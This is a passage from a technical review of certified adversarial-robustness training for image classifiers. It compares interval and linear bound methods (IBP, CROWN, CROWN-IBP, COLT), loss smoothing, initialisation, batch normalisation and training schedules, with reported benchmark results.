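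The table also shows that the paradox depends on the radius. At 2/255, all the tighter bounds beat IBP by at least five points. Jovanović and colleagues found that the paradox rarely appears at small radii. On their dense MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, DeepZ certified 92.5% and IBP 89.5%. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Balauca and colleagues found that ordinary training on CROWN gave 53.16% and IBP 45.36%. On their smaller network, however, IBP was about one point ahead.

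Continuity and sensitivity, as Jovanović and colleagues define them, don't depend on the radius. DeepZ uses the same formula at radius 0.1 as at 0.3, but it does better than IBP at one radius and worse at the other. Explaining this requires adding that a larger box makes more neurons unstable, which creates more places where the loss can jump or bend. That is reasonable, but the definitions alone don't predict where the order will reverse.

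### Weights that stay too small

Zhang and colleagues had earlier conjectured that training on tight linear bounds regularises the network too strongly, especially at large radii. They trained a small MNIST network while increasing the radius from 0 to 0.3 and tracked the size of the weights in its second layer. With a tight linear bound, the weights did not grow, and they began to shrink slightly at a radius of about 0.2, around when the error rate started to climb. With the mixed CROWN-IBP method, the weights kept growing and the error rate did not rise much.

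Small weights limit how sharply a network can separate classes, so they could explain the loss of accuracy. But Balauca and colleagues expect looser bounds to regularise more than tight ones, because a looser bound overstates the effect of each weight and so pushes training to shrink that weight more. They did find that natural accuracy was lower with the tighter bound, at 85.70% for CROWN compared with 91.02% for IBP on MNIST at 0.3. Either too much regularisation or an optimiser that got stuck would have this effect.

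Lee and colleagues suggest that small weights result from a failed search. In their account, a network trained on a tight bound settles early into weights that suit a small radius, can't leave them because the loss is not smooth, and ends up with small weights as the radius grows. It is equally possible that the tight loss is lowest at small weights when the radius is large, in which case a better optimiser would end up there too. Zhang and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations because it follows only the weights that gradient descent reached, not the best weights for each loss. Telling the two apart requires keeping the tight bound and changing only the optimiser, as Balauca and colleagues did with Gaussian loss smoothing.

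## Changing the optimiser so that tight bounds can be trained

If tight bounds train badly because their losses jump and bend, a search that copes with such losses should find better weights with the same bounds. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss L at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + η) over random η,

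where every entry of the noise η is an independent normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise affects only the weights. The images and the boxes around them stay the same, unlike in randomised smoothing.

### What smoothing does to a step

Take a loss with a single weight w that equals 0 when w is zero or negative and 1 when w is positive. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent started at w = 0.1 never moves. The smoothed loss is the probability that w plus the noise is positive:

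L_σ(w) = Φ(w/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed loss at w = 0.1 is 0.84 and its slope is 2.42. Gradient descent now moves left, past the old jump, to where the loss is low.

The value of σ can be too small or too large. With σ = 0.01, the slope at w = 0.1 is practically zero because noise of that size almost never reaches the step. With σ = 10, the slope never exceeds 0.04, so the loss is almost flat.

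Balauca and colleagues prove that smoothing makes any loss that doesn't grow too fast infinitely differentiable. They also prove that it makes local minima shallower, assuming σ is small enough for the noise to stay inside the valley around the minimum. In one of their examples, σ = 0.5 removes a bad local minimum, but σ = 1 moves the global minimum far from its true position. So although a smoothed loss is easier to descend, minimising it may not give the best weights.

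They also plotted the CROWN loss of a small network along the direction of its gradient. Smoothing with σ = 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and σ = 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely. Yet they started training with an even larger σ of 0.001, and one of their methods worked about equally well with values from 0.001 to 0.01. Plots along one line through one set of weights are evidently a poor guide to which σ works in training.

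### Two estimates of the smoothed gradient

For a real network the average over all possible noise has no usable formula, so training has to estimate its gradient from samples. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration, or PGPE, needs only values of the loss. It draws noise vectors η, evaluates the loss at θ + η and θ − η, and uses

estimated gradient ∝ Σ η × [L(θ + η) − L(θ − η)], summed over the sampled η.

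In the step example at w = 0.1, a sample of η = 0.15 puts the two points on opposite sides of the jump, and the difference in loss shows which direction lowers the loss. A sample of 0.05 leaves both points on the high side and contributes nothing. On average, PGPE follows the true gradient of the smoothed loss, including the effect of the jumps. But the estimate can only point in directions that were sampled. Balauca and colleagues used 128 pairs of points per step for networks with several thousand weights.

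Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) computes the ordinary gradient at a few noisy copies of the weights and averages the results. Each gradient covers all the weights, so two copies are enough in practice. But RGS doesn't account for jumps. In the step example, the slope is zero at every sampled point, so the average is also zero.

CROWN's one-neuron example, ReLU(x + w) + 1, shows that RGS can even give a gradient with the wrong sign. CROWN's lower bound is 1 when w is just below 0 and drops to the value of w when w is just above 0. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed bound has a slope of −3.5 at w = 0, which correctly shows the bound getting worse as w increases. RGS averages the slopes on either side of 0, which are 0 and 1, and gets +0.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss, but they use it because it is up to 40 times faster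 than PGPE.

### Results on very small networks

Most of the PGPE experiments use a network with two convolutional layers and an output layer. This network has 5,200 weights on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with natural accuracy in brackets. "Ordinary" means gradient descent without smoothing.

| Data set and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, PGPE | CROWN, RGS |
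|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 (96.02) | 90.04 (95.95) | 91.53 (97.44) | 91.88 (97.37) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 (91.02) | 66.69 (85.70) | 74.28 (91.05) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 (48.05) | 36.72 (47.70) | 38.95 (54.17) | 41.14 (54.93) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 (34.63) | 22.97 (33.06) | 22.19 (31.37) | – |

At the two small radii, ordinary training with CROWN scored about a point below IBP, and both kinds of smoothing raised it above IBP. On MNIST at 0.3, the gap was 10.5 points and PGPE recovered 7.6 of them, but PGPE did not narrow the gap at 8/255.

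PGPE is otherwise a weaker optimiser than gradient descent. On the IBP loss, which is already continuous, switching to PGPE lowered certified accuracy by three to four points in every setting. CROWN still gained from the switch in three of the four settings, and among the networks trained with PGPE, it beat IBP in all four.

Different starting points weaken the evidence for this reversal. To save time, Balauca and colleagues started every PGPE run from an adversarially trained network, while the ordinary runs started from untrained weights. A slow optimiser stays near its starting point, and a tight bound pushes it away from an already robust network less strongly than IBP does. In a separate MNIST test of how many samples PGPE needs, the starting network already had a certified accuracy of 94.02%. PGPE raised this to 94.19% with the usual 128 pairs and to 94.50% with 512 pairs, a run that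 took 1,192 GPU-hours. These scores are higher than those in the main comparison, so the settings must have differed, but they suggest that much of PGPE's result may come from the adversarial training before it.

RGS provides a cleaner test because it differed from ordinary training on CROWN only in the noise. The initialisation method, schedule and other settings were the same. RGS had higher certified accuracy on all five combinations of network and data set where the two methods can be compared, all at small radii. The gain was 14.2 points on a network with 1,100 weights and between 1.2 and 4.4 points on the others.

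On the small MNIST network at radius 0.1, RGS raised the certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP (R) from 88.76% to 90.71% and that of CROWN by a similar amount, but lowered IBP's from 91.23% to 90.46%. If the weight noise in RGS helped only by making networks generalise better, it should have helped IBP too. This result is for one network at one radius, but it is what we would expect if the noise helps with difficulties that IBP's loss doesn't have.

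The success of RGS also suggests that jumps in the loss are not the main difficulty at these radii. Averaging gradients can even out bends in the loss but can't account for jumps. On the network with 1,100 weights, ordinary training on CROWN certified 68.47% of the images, RGS 82.66% and PGPE 85.00%. RGS therefore achieved most of PGPE's improvement over ordinary training, and it did so without an adversarially trained start.

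Because PGPE needs no gradients, it can also train on bounds that can't be differentiated. Balauca and colleagues tried α-CROWN, which adjusts the slope of each unstable neuron's lower limit to tighten the bound. On the 1,100-weight network, it certified 85.15% of 10,000 images, only 15 more images than CROWN. They note that PGPE could also use branch and bound or the multi-neuron relaxations that look promising in theory, but the computation required would restrict it to tiny networks.

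### Larger networks and larger radii

RGS made it possible to train five-layer networks. The next table compares its certified accuracies with those of IBP and MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with the IBP loss. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. Leading methods normally use the seven-layer network.

| Data set and radius | Layers | Weights | IBP | MTL-IBP | CROWN, ordinary | CROWN, RGS |
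|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5 | 166,000 | 95.82 | 96.25 | 95.95 | 97.15 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5, wider | 1.25 million | – | 97.17 | – | 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 | 281,000 | 45.36 | 53.81 | 53.16 | 54.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5, wider | 1.25 million | – | 56.36 | – | 59.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7 | 17.2 million | 55.99 | 63.24 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5 | 1.17 million | 13.92 | 18.07 | – | 19.73 |
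| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7 | 17.3 million | 19.82 | 27.73 | – | – |

On the same five-layer network, CROWN with RGS beat MTL-IBP in every comparison, by 0.4 to 3 points. Its natural accuracy was also higher, for example 72.64% against 70.60% on the wider CIFAR-10 network. So a sound loss with a tighter bound did better here than MTL-IBP's unsound loss, even though Balauca and colleagues had tuned MTL-IBP for these networks.

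Smoothing accounts for only part of CROWN's lead over IBP on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. CROWN was already 7.8 points ahead with ordinary gradient descent, and RGS added another 1.8. There are no CROWN results with ordinary gradient descent for the wider networks or TinyImageNet, so smoothing's contribution there is unknown.

At larger radii, CROWN training with smoothing alone still certified less than IBP. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP reached 29.12% certified accuracy and CROWN with RGS reached 25.25%. When Balauca and colleagues started the same CROWN training from the IBP-trained weights, it reached 29.25%. On MNIST at 0.3, starting from IBP-trained weights raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 87.04% to 88.69%, compared with 87.71% for IBP and 88.68% for MTL-IBP.

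They attribute the poor results from scratch to CROWN regularising too weakly at large radii, where many neurons are unstable and the network needs stronger regularisation to become easy to certify. But both runs minimised the same loss, and starting from the IBP weights improved the result by four points. This suggests that training from scratch still misses good weights, even with smoothing. Alternatively, the second run may have stayed near the IBP weights even though the CROWN loss is higher there than where the first run ended. Comparing the CROWN loss at the end of both runs would show which explanation is right.

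### Starting with a tight bound and ending with IBP

Researchers had found ways around the problem before anyone smoothed the loss. The CROWN-IBP method, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the bound during training. Its lower bound on each margin is

β × (bound from CROWN-IBP (R)) + (1 − β) × (bound from IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains sound. As the radius grows from zero to its target, β, the weight on the tighter bound, falls from 1 to 0. Training therefore relies mainly on the tighter bound early on, when IBP's bounds are so loose that training can diverge, and on IBP later, at the large radii where tight linear bounds perform poorly. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

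They compared this with plain IBP on the same large network. With no ordinary loss mixed in, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 28.78% to 33.06% and natural accuracy from 40.59% to 45.98%. On MNIST at 0.3, certified accuracy rose from 90.24% to 92.35%. They found the same advantage on various smaller architectures and with ramp-ups of different lengths, though retuning both methods could change the size of the advantage.

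Once β reaches 0, CROWN-IBP minimises the same loss as IBP on the same architecture, yet it ends up with better weights. So at these radii, gradient descent on the IBP loss alone missed weights that suited IBP better than the ones it found. This suggests that optimisation can fail with IBP too, although the paradox of certified training makes IBP look like the bound that is easy to optimise.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated that full CROWN, which substitutes backwards from every hidden neuron, takes about L × n times as long as an ordinary forward pass for a network with L layers of n neurons each. CROWN-IBP needs only one backward substitution per class, so it takes about ten times as long as a forward pass on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Even this becomes slow with hundreds of classes. A later refinement called loss fusion treats the training loss as the network's only output, so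 it needs only one backward substitution regardless of the number of classes.

### Training one layer at a time

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) took a different approach, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT). According to Jovanović and colleagues, Balunovic and Vechev had conjectured that tight relaxations create hard optimisation problems. COLT avoids part of the problem by holding the relaxed layers fixed.

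COLT starts with adversarial training on the input box. It then freezes the first layer and computes a convex region that contains everything this layer can output for the box. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which uses the same scheme, describes such a region as

all points a + A e, with every entry of e between −1 and 1,

where a is the centre and the matrix A gives the region its shape. An attack searches this region for the points that the remaining layers handle worst, and training corrects those layers on them. COLT then freezes the next layer and repeats the procedure with a new region. The region often contains points that no input can produce, so the later layers also learn to withstand the errors that the relaxation introduces.

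The weights behind the region are frozen, so the gradient never passes through their bounds, and jumps or bends in those bounds can't distort it. But training can't revise a layer once it is frozen. To prepare each layer, COLT adds a penalty on its unstable neurons. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the penalty multiplies how far each neuron's input can go below zero by how far it can go above, and adds up the products. It is zero when every neuron is stable. Each stage also introduces its new loss gradually.

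On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% natural accuracy. The best competing result that Balunovic and Vechev cite is 54.0% certified and 71.5% natural accuracy, which matches CROWN-IBP's. Years later, CROWN with RGS reached a slightly lower certified accuracy of 59.34%, although the networks and verifiers were different.

These results don't isolate the effect of the search, because COLT also changed the loss and added a penalty. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) questions whether attacks on hidden layers make bounds tighter. In its experiments, strong adversarial points were easy to find when the region was loose, but they lay far from the region's boundary, so training on them doesn't guarantee that the region shrinks. The paper also found that most of the improvement came from attacking the first two layers.

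*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* says COLT is strong at small radii but relatively hard to deploy because it is complex and has separate stages. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020) warns in the instructions published with the code that certifying the 10,000 test images can take several days.

### Why the leading methods still train with IBP

The experiments with RGS support the view that tight bounds give bad results partly because the search is poor. At small radii, on networks with up to about 300,000 weights, adding noise to the weights was enough to improve CROWN in every direct comparison. Yet the leading methods still use IBP, mainly because it takes much less compute. On CIFAR-10, training the smaller five-layer network with CROWN and RGS took about 350 GPU-hours, calculated from the time per pass that Balauca and colleagues report. IBP took one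 hour on the same type of GPU, and MTL-IBP just over three. PGPE would have taken an estimated 7,200 GPU-hours.

CROWN is the main reason training takes so much computation. The smoothing in RGS only doubles the computation needed to train on CROWN, but CROWN itself was too computationally demanding for Balauca and colleagues to run on the seven-layer network.

IBP takes so little compute that researchers can use it to train much larger networks, and at present a larger network helps more than a tighter bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 63.24% certified accuracy with the seven-layer network, nearly four points more than the best result with RGS. Plain IBP on the seven-layer network did about as well as CROWN with RGS on a network one-sixtieth the size. A tight bound would probably help the large network too, since IBP's errors tend to grow with depth, but nobody has shown this.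 At 8/255, a tighter bound might not help even with unlimited computing time, because CROWN with RGS gained almost nothing over IBP there.

Work from 2026 continues in the same direction. De Palma combines IBP bounds with attacks and tries to recover lost accuracy by training the network to imitate the features of an adversarially trained one. Melis and colleagues write that tighter relaxations "consistently yield worse performance" than IBP. This is too strong, since CROWN beat IBP on the five-layer networks at small radii even without smoothing. But the claim is fair at larger radii, and there are no CROWN results to contradict it for networks of the size now in common use.

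## Initialisation, normalisation and training schedules

IBP's loss is continuous, but gradient descent still tends to fail on it from an ordinary random start. Gowal and colleagues called plain IBP training difficult and unstable, and for several years researchers compensated by training for hundreds or thousands of passes through the data. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the intervals before training begins.

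### How fast the intervals widen

Suppose a layer has n inputs, zero biases, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its inputs are the outputs of a ReLU layer, and every interval entering that ReLU has radius r.

The ReLU halves the radius on average, because it keeps only the part of an interval that lies above zero. With random weights, an interval centred at c is as likely as one centred at −c, and the parts of these two above zero add up to exactly one full interval. The affine layer then multiplies each of the n radii by the absolute value of a weight and adds up the results. The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π), so

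new radius = n × σ√(2/π) × r/2 = r × nσ/√(2π).

Networks with ReLUs usually start from Kaiming initialisation, which sets σ = √(2/n). Each layer then widens the intervals by a factor of √(n/π). *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same factor. For n = 512 it is about 12.8, so six such layers make the intervals about 4 million times wider.

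Kaiming initialisation keeps ordinary signals at a constant size from layer to layer by making weights proportional to 1/√n. This works because most of the terms in a sum of n terms with random signs cancel, so the sum's typical size grows only as √n. Radii are never negative, so they can't cancel, and their sum grows as n.

The largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has five convolutional layers followed by two dense ones. From first to last, the neurons in these layers have 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152, 32,768 and 512 inputs. The first layer has no ReLU before it, which doubles its growth factor. The seven factors multiply to a total growth of about 500 million. At an input radius of 8/255, each logit's interval would therefore have a radius of about 16 million at initialisation, while the logits themselves are around 1. Certifying an image with a margin of 3 at the same input radius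 requires a total growth below about 96, so training must reduce the growth by a factor of several million.

With such an initialisation, the ordinary loss is a little over 2 and the worst-case loss is in the millions. The gradient then depends on the width of the intervals and very little on the labels. Shrinking all the weights or switching off neurons lowers the loss fastest, and either can produce a network that gives the same output for every image. With ten classes, the worst-case loss of such a network is log 10, about 2.3, at every radius. Wang, Shi and colleagues kept the radius fixed from the start, and their failed runs probably produced networks like this.

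### Weights scaled for intervals

Shi and colleagues proposed three remedies. One is to choose σ so that the factor nσ/√(2π) equals 1:

σ = √(2π)/n.

For n = 512, the standard deviation is then 0.0049 instead of 0.0625. In the large CIFAR-10 network, the logit intervals start with a radius of 2ε instead of 500 million times ε, and the worst-case loss starts barely above 2.3.

Before training, IBP certifies exactly the same images under the new initialisation as under the old one. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies every later value and interval radius by the same constant. The new initialisation therefore shrinks the logits and their intervals by the same factor, here about 260 million, and leaves their ratio unchanged. Propagation tightness, the width of the optimal output interval divided by the width of IBP's, is also unchanged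 because both widths shrink by that factor. The new initialisation does improve the scale of the loss and its gradients. However, it also makes the network's output almost zero for every image, so training has to increase the logits again without letting their intervals grow with them.

### Batch normalisation

The second remedy restores the signal. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that takes the values z of one neuron over the current batch of training images, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation s. It then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

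output = γ(z − m)/s + β.

Shi and colleagues place such a layer before every ReLU. According to Mao and colleagues, the usual practice is to compute m and s from the unperturbed images and use the same values for the interval bounds. For IBP, the layer is then an affine step that turns a radius r into |γ|r/s.

Subtracting the mean also centres each neuron's values at zero, so at the start every neuron is positive for some images and negative for others. Shi and colleagues introduced batch normalisation mainly for this effect, because they found that IBP training leaves too many neurons inactive.

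However, dividing by s largely undoes the special initialisation. If all of a neuron's weights are 12.8 times smaller, so is s, and the division cancels the change. When the values are roughly normal, the radius grows by a factor of about 0.68√n per layer, whatever σ is. For n = 512 this factor is about 15, slightly more than with Kaiming weights and no normalisation. Only the output layer keeps its smaller bounds, because no batch normalisation follows it.

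Small starting weights may still help because training can change them faster relative to their size. Adam, the optimiser that Mao and colleagues use, changes each weight in its first step by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. At their rate of 0.0005, that is 10% of a typical weight under the new initialisation and less than 1% under Kaiming's. Batch normalisation removes the overall scale of a neuron's weights, so only their relative sizes matter, and these can change about thirteen times faster at first than under Kaiming's initialisation.

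### How neurons die

Shrinking an interval inside the network never worsens IBP's bounds on the margins. The gradient of the worst-case loss can therefore only push the lower bound l of each neuron's input up and the upper bound u down.

For an unstable neuron, the ReLU turns [l, u] into [0, u], so a small change in l has no effect and the gradient with respect to l is zero. Only the downward push on u remains. Training can lower u by narrowing the interval, which is the purpose of the method, or by moving the whole interval down, which brings the neuron closer to being switched off.

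Suppose a neuron feeds directly into the margin, and its input is 0.4 on the actual image and lies between −0.2 and 1 over the box.

| Weight to the margin | Contribution on the actual image | Contribution to IBP's lower bound | Effect of the IBP gradient on the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +0.8 | 0 | none |
| −2 | −0.8 | −2 | pushes u down |

The neuron with the positive weight helps to classify the image, but the IBP loss ignores its contribution and provides no gradient to make it active throughout the box. The neuron with the negative weight lowers the bound more than it lowers the actual margin, and the gradient reduces its activation further. Wide intervals make more neurons unstable, so this bias is strongest at the start of training and after large increases in the radius.

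If u is below zero for the boxes around all training images, the neuron outputs 0 throughout those boxes, and no gradient passes back through its ReLU. Its weights, bias, and batch normalisation scale and shift then stop changing, except through any penalty on large weights. The ordinary loss can't reactivate the neuron either, because it is also inactive on the unperturbed images.

Changes in earlier layers can reactivate a dead neuron by accident. A growing radius can also raise the neuron's upper bound u above zero, but the neuron is then unstable, and the IBP gradient pushes u back down. Mao and colleagues note that dead neurons are hard to reactivate and that, even with the remedies of Shi and colleagues, IBP still keeps too few neurons in use at large radii.

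### A penalty during the ramp-up

The third remedy is a regulariser that acts only during the ramp-up, a phase that Shi and colleagues call warm-up. It has two parts, and one of them limits the growth of the intervals. Let w₀ be the average width of the input intervals and w_i the average width just before the i-th ReLU layer. The penalty for that layer is

max(0, 1 − (w₀/w_i)/τ), with τ = 0.5.

The penalty is zero when the intervals are at most twice as wide as at the input, 0.5 when they are four times as wide, and approaches 1 as they become very wide. Narrowing very wide intervals barely changes it, so going from 1,000 to 500 times the input width lowers it by only 0.002. In a deep network whose intervals explode, the penalty therefore mainly affects the early layers at first, and later layers only after the growth before them has shrunk.

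The other part balances active and inactive neurons. For each layer, it compares the sum of the interval centres of neurons that are active throughout the box with the corresponding sum for inactive neurons, ignoring signs. It also compares how spread out the centres are in each group. In either comparison, the layer is penalised if the smaller value is less than half the larger. The centres are taken before the ReLU, where inactive neurons still have a gradient, so the penalty can reactivate a dead neuron when the loss itself cannot.

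Shi and colleagues multiply both parts of the regulariser by a weight that decreases to zero as the radius reaches its target. The final stage of training therefore minimises the IBP loss alone, and the regulariser affects that stage only through the network parameters it starts from. Mao and colleagues use a weight of 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for TinyImageNet.

### Raising the radius slowly

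Before these remedies existed, Gowal and colleagues had stabilised IBP training with the two schedules mentioned earlier, one for the radius and one for the weights of the two losses. While the radius is small, wide intervals cost little, so the network can learn to classify images while it gradually reduces the growth from layer to layer. The other schedule concerns the loss,

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss,

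where κ decreases from 1 to 1/2 during training.

Gowal and colleagues compared training with and without the gradual increase in radius and concluded that the increase is necessary. They also found that the schedule for κ gives more balanced networks with higher natural accuracy. Later researchers have largely abandoned the κ schedule. After tuning, Mao and colleagues gave the ordinary loss zero weight for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every data set. For some newer methods that also use attacks, they were surprised to find that a weight of up to 0.3 improved both natural and certified accuracy at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues brought κ back and let their search choose its start and end values, because they did not want to assume that earlier choices were right.

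The training radius can also rise above the test radius, which Gowal and colleagues found helps networks generalise. Their best MNIST results at radii of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all come from training at 0.4. Natural accuracy was 98.34%, and certified accuracy was 95.52% at 0.2, 91.95% at 0.3 and 85.12% at 0.4. Mao and colleagues likewise train at 0.2 for tests at 0.1 on MNIST, but train at the test radius for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

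A slow ramp-up does not prevent exploding intervals. Suppose the radius rises in equal steps to 2/255 over 80 passes through CIFAR-10, with 128 images per batch. The first of these roughly 31,000 steps raises the radius to 0.00000025. Even at that radius, the large network with Kaiming weights and no normalisation gives each logit an interval of radius 130. Training has to reduce this growth greatly within the first few passes, before the network has learned much about the images. Kaulen and colleagues write that the original method needed hundreds of ramp-up passes to be stable.

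With all three remedies, Shi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 160 passes in total and reached 34.97% certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 they needed 80 passes for 17.64%. For comparison, Jovanović and colleagues gave IBP 3,200 passes on CIFAR-10, following earlier papers. The schedules that Mao and colleagues used in 2025 are similar to the short ones:

| Data set and radius | Passes in the ramp-up | Passes in total |
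|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 and 0.3 | 20 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80 | 160 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 120 | 240 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 160 |

On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks first get one pass of ordinary training. The learning rate stays constant while the perturbation radius increases, and is then divided by five twice. Training with IBP at a radius of 8/255 took about three hours on a single consumer graphics card.

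### Faults in the code for batch normalisation

Batch normalisation makes a network's output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, which is easy to handle incorrectly in certified training. Mao and colleagues found two faults in published code. Papers rarely describe such details, so other researchers could have found these faults only by reading the code closely.

Batch normalisation can become inaccurate when a batch is too large for the graphics card's memory. Programs then split the batch into parts, compute a gradient for each and add up the gradients before changing the weights. For most layers, this gives the same result as processing the whole batch at once. Batch normalisation, however, computes its mean and standard deviation from each part separately, and small parts give poor estimates. The random error of the mean is about 9% of a standard deviation with 128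 images and 25% with 16. Mao and colleagues first run the whole batch through the network once to obtain the statistics, then use them for every part. The extra run takes little time compared with computing the bounds and gradients.

The other fault affects losses with several terms. The programs computed the ordinary loss with the current batch's statistics, but used running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss. Because m and s are part of the function, the two terms were losses of slightly different networks, so their weighted sum was not the loss of either. Mao and colleagues say this prevented earlier work from combining the two terms, forcing it to give the ordinary loss no weight. They instead set the statistics once per batch and use them for the attack and every term. For testing, they recompute the statistics over the training data, because the running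 averages lag behind the changing weights.

It is uncertain how much these corrections improve the networks. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The corrected code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after tuning. The first difference, eight images out of 10,000, is smaller than the typical variation between random seeds. But plain IBP doesn't use an attack or, in this setting, the ordinary loss, so the second fault could hardly have affected it.

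Mao and colleagues found much larger differences when they ran their own code and an earlier paper's code with the same settings on a smaller, five-layer MNIST network. Certified accuracy with IBP was 92.88% in their code and 81.81% in the earlier code, and with MTL-IBP it was 92.49% and 91.45%. The settings may have favoured their code, which they had used to tune them on a larger network. The gap is also largest for IBP, which the second fault affects least, so something other than the handling of statistics probably contributed. Mao and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the effect of the corrections from that of tuning, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

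### Convergence, speed and the final network

Of these remedies, gradually increasing the radius most clearly affects whether training succeeds at all. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase indispensable, and later methods have kept it but made it shorter. The package of changes from Shi and colleagues mainly makes training faster, since it cut the number of passes over CIFAR-10 to about a twentieth of what was common.

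It is harder to tell whether the final networks are also better, because most comparisons change the loss as well. The results below are percentages for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training procedure | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| long schedule, worst-case loss only | 40.59 | 28.78 |
| long schedule, ordinary loss with a final weight of 1/2 | 49.49 | 32.04 |
| three remedies, 160 passes | 48.94 | 34.97 |
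| three remedies, corrected code, 240 passes | 48.51 | 35.28 |

The second row shows the result of Gowal and colleagues. The newer procedures gained about three points of certified accuracy over it and lost up to one point of natural accuracy. At 2/255, Shi and colleagues gained 2.8 points of certified accuracy and lost 3.3 points of natural accuracy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trading natural accuracy for certified accuracy, since Gowal and colleagues gave half the final weight to the ordinary loss.

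Comparing the first and last rows is fairer. Zhang and colleagues obtained the first result as a baseline for CROWN-IBP, and Mao and colleagues obtained the last. Both procedures end by minimising only the worst-case loss, and the networks have the same convolutional and dense layers, yet the newer network's natural accuracy is 7.9 points higher and its certified accuracy is 6.5 points higher. Mao and colleagues used a stronger verifier, but at this radius a nearly exact verifier had certified only half a point more than IBP on Gowal and colleagues' network.

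Batch normalisation does not let the newer network represent any function that the plain one cannot. After training, m, s, γ and β are fixed numbers, and one can merge them into the weights and biases of the layer before. The merged network computes the same function, and IBP gives it the same bounds. The plain architecture therefore has weights that are much better on both measures than those the long schedule found, which is evidence that the long schedule's search failed. However, the procedures also differed in details such as the learning rate, and the accuracies are for test images, so part of the gap could be better generalisation.

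Further work on the same procedure has helped at 2/255 but not at 8/255. With corrected and tuned IBP training, Mao and colleagues certified 55.32% of the images at 2/255, averaged over three random seeds, compared with the 52.85% published earlier. At 8/255 they certified 34.99%, almost the same as the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues had reached four years before.

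## Width, depth and layer type

A network's architecture affects how much IBP overestimates the range of its output. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured this overestimate with propagation tightness, the ratio mentioned earlier. They used it to explain why widening a network increases the number of images that can be certified, while deepening it does not.

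### Propagation tightness

The ratio is easiest to define for a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no ReLUs. With two layers, it computes W₂W₁x. If the input box has radius ε in every coordinate, then

true output radius = |W₂W₁| ε and IBP output radius = |W₂| |W₁| ε,

where the bars again denote absolute values and ε stands for a vector with that number in every entry. Propagation tightness is the true radius divided by the IBP radius. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 IBP loses nothing.

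Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second layer adds h₁ and h₂. The product of the weight matrices, [1, 1] and [[1, 1], [1, −1]], is [2, 0], so the network computes 2x₁ and its true output radius is 2ε. IBP gives h₁ and h₂ a radius of 2ε each and adds these to get 4ε, because it counts x₂ twice even though x₂ cancels in the sum. The tightness is therefore 1/2.

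In a ReLU network, the active neurons depend on the input. Mao and colleagues therefore take one input, remove the neurons that are inactive there, and compute the ratio for the linear network that remains. For x between 0 and 1, the ratio is 1 for network A from the earlier example and 1/2 for network B. This ratio is exact only for boxes too small to switch any ReLU on or off. To test it on larger boxes, Mao and colleagues computed the true ratio for a three-layer MNIST network with an exact solver. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. The larger radius commonly used for MNIST, 0.3, is well beyond that range.

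### When interval bounds are exact

Every path from an input to an output passes through one hidden neuron and contributes the product of the two weights along it. The output's true response to the input is the sum of these products, while IBP adds their absolute values. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input-output pair, no two of these products have opposite signs. All-positive weights satisfy this condition, but so do many others.

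If no weight is zero, the condition severely restricts what the network can compute. The sign of each path is the product of its two weights' signs. All paths between the same two ends must agree, so the signs of any one hidden neuron's weights determine every sign in the product matrix. For a network with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are then free, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10. In an image classifier, the classes would fall into two groups at any given image, and brightening any pixel would raise all the logits in one group and lower all those in the other.

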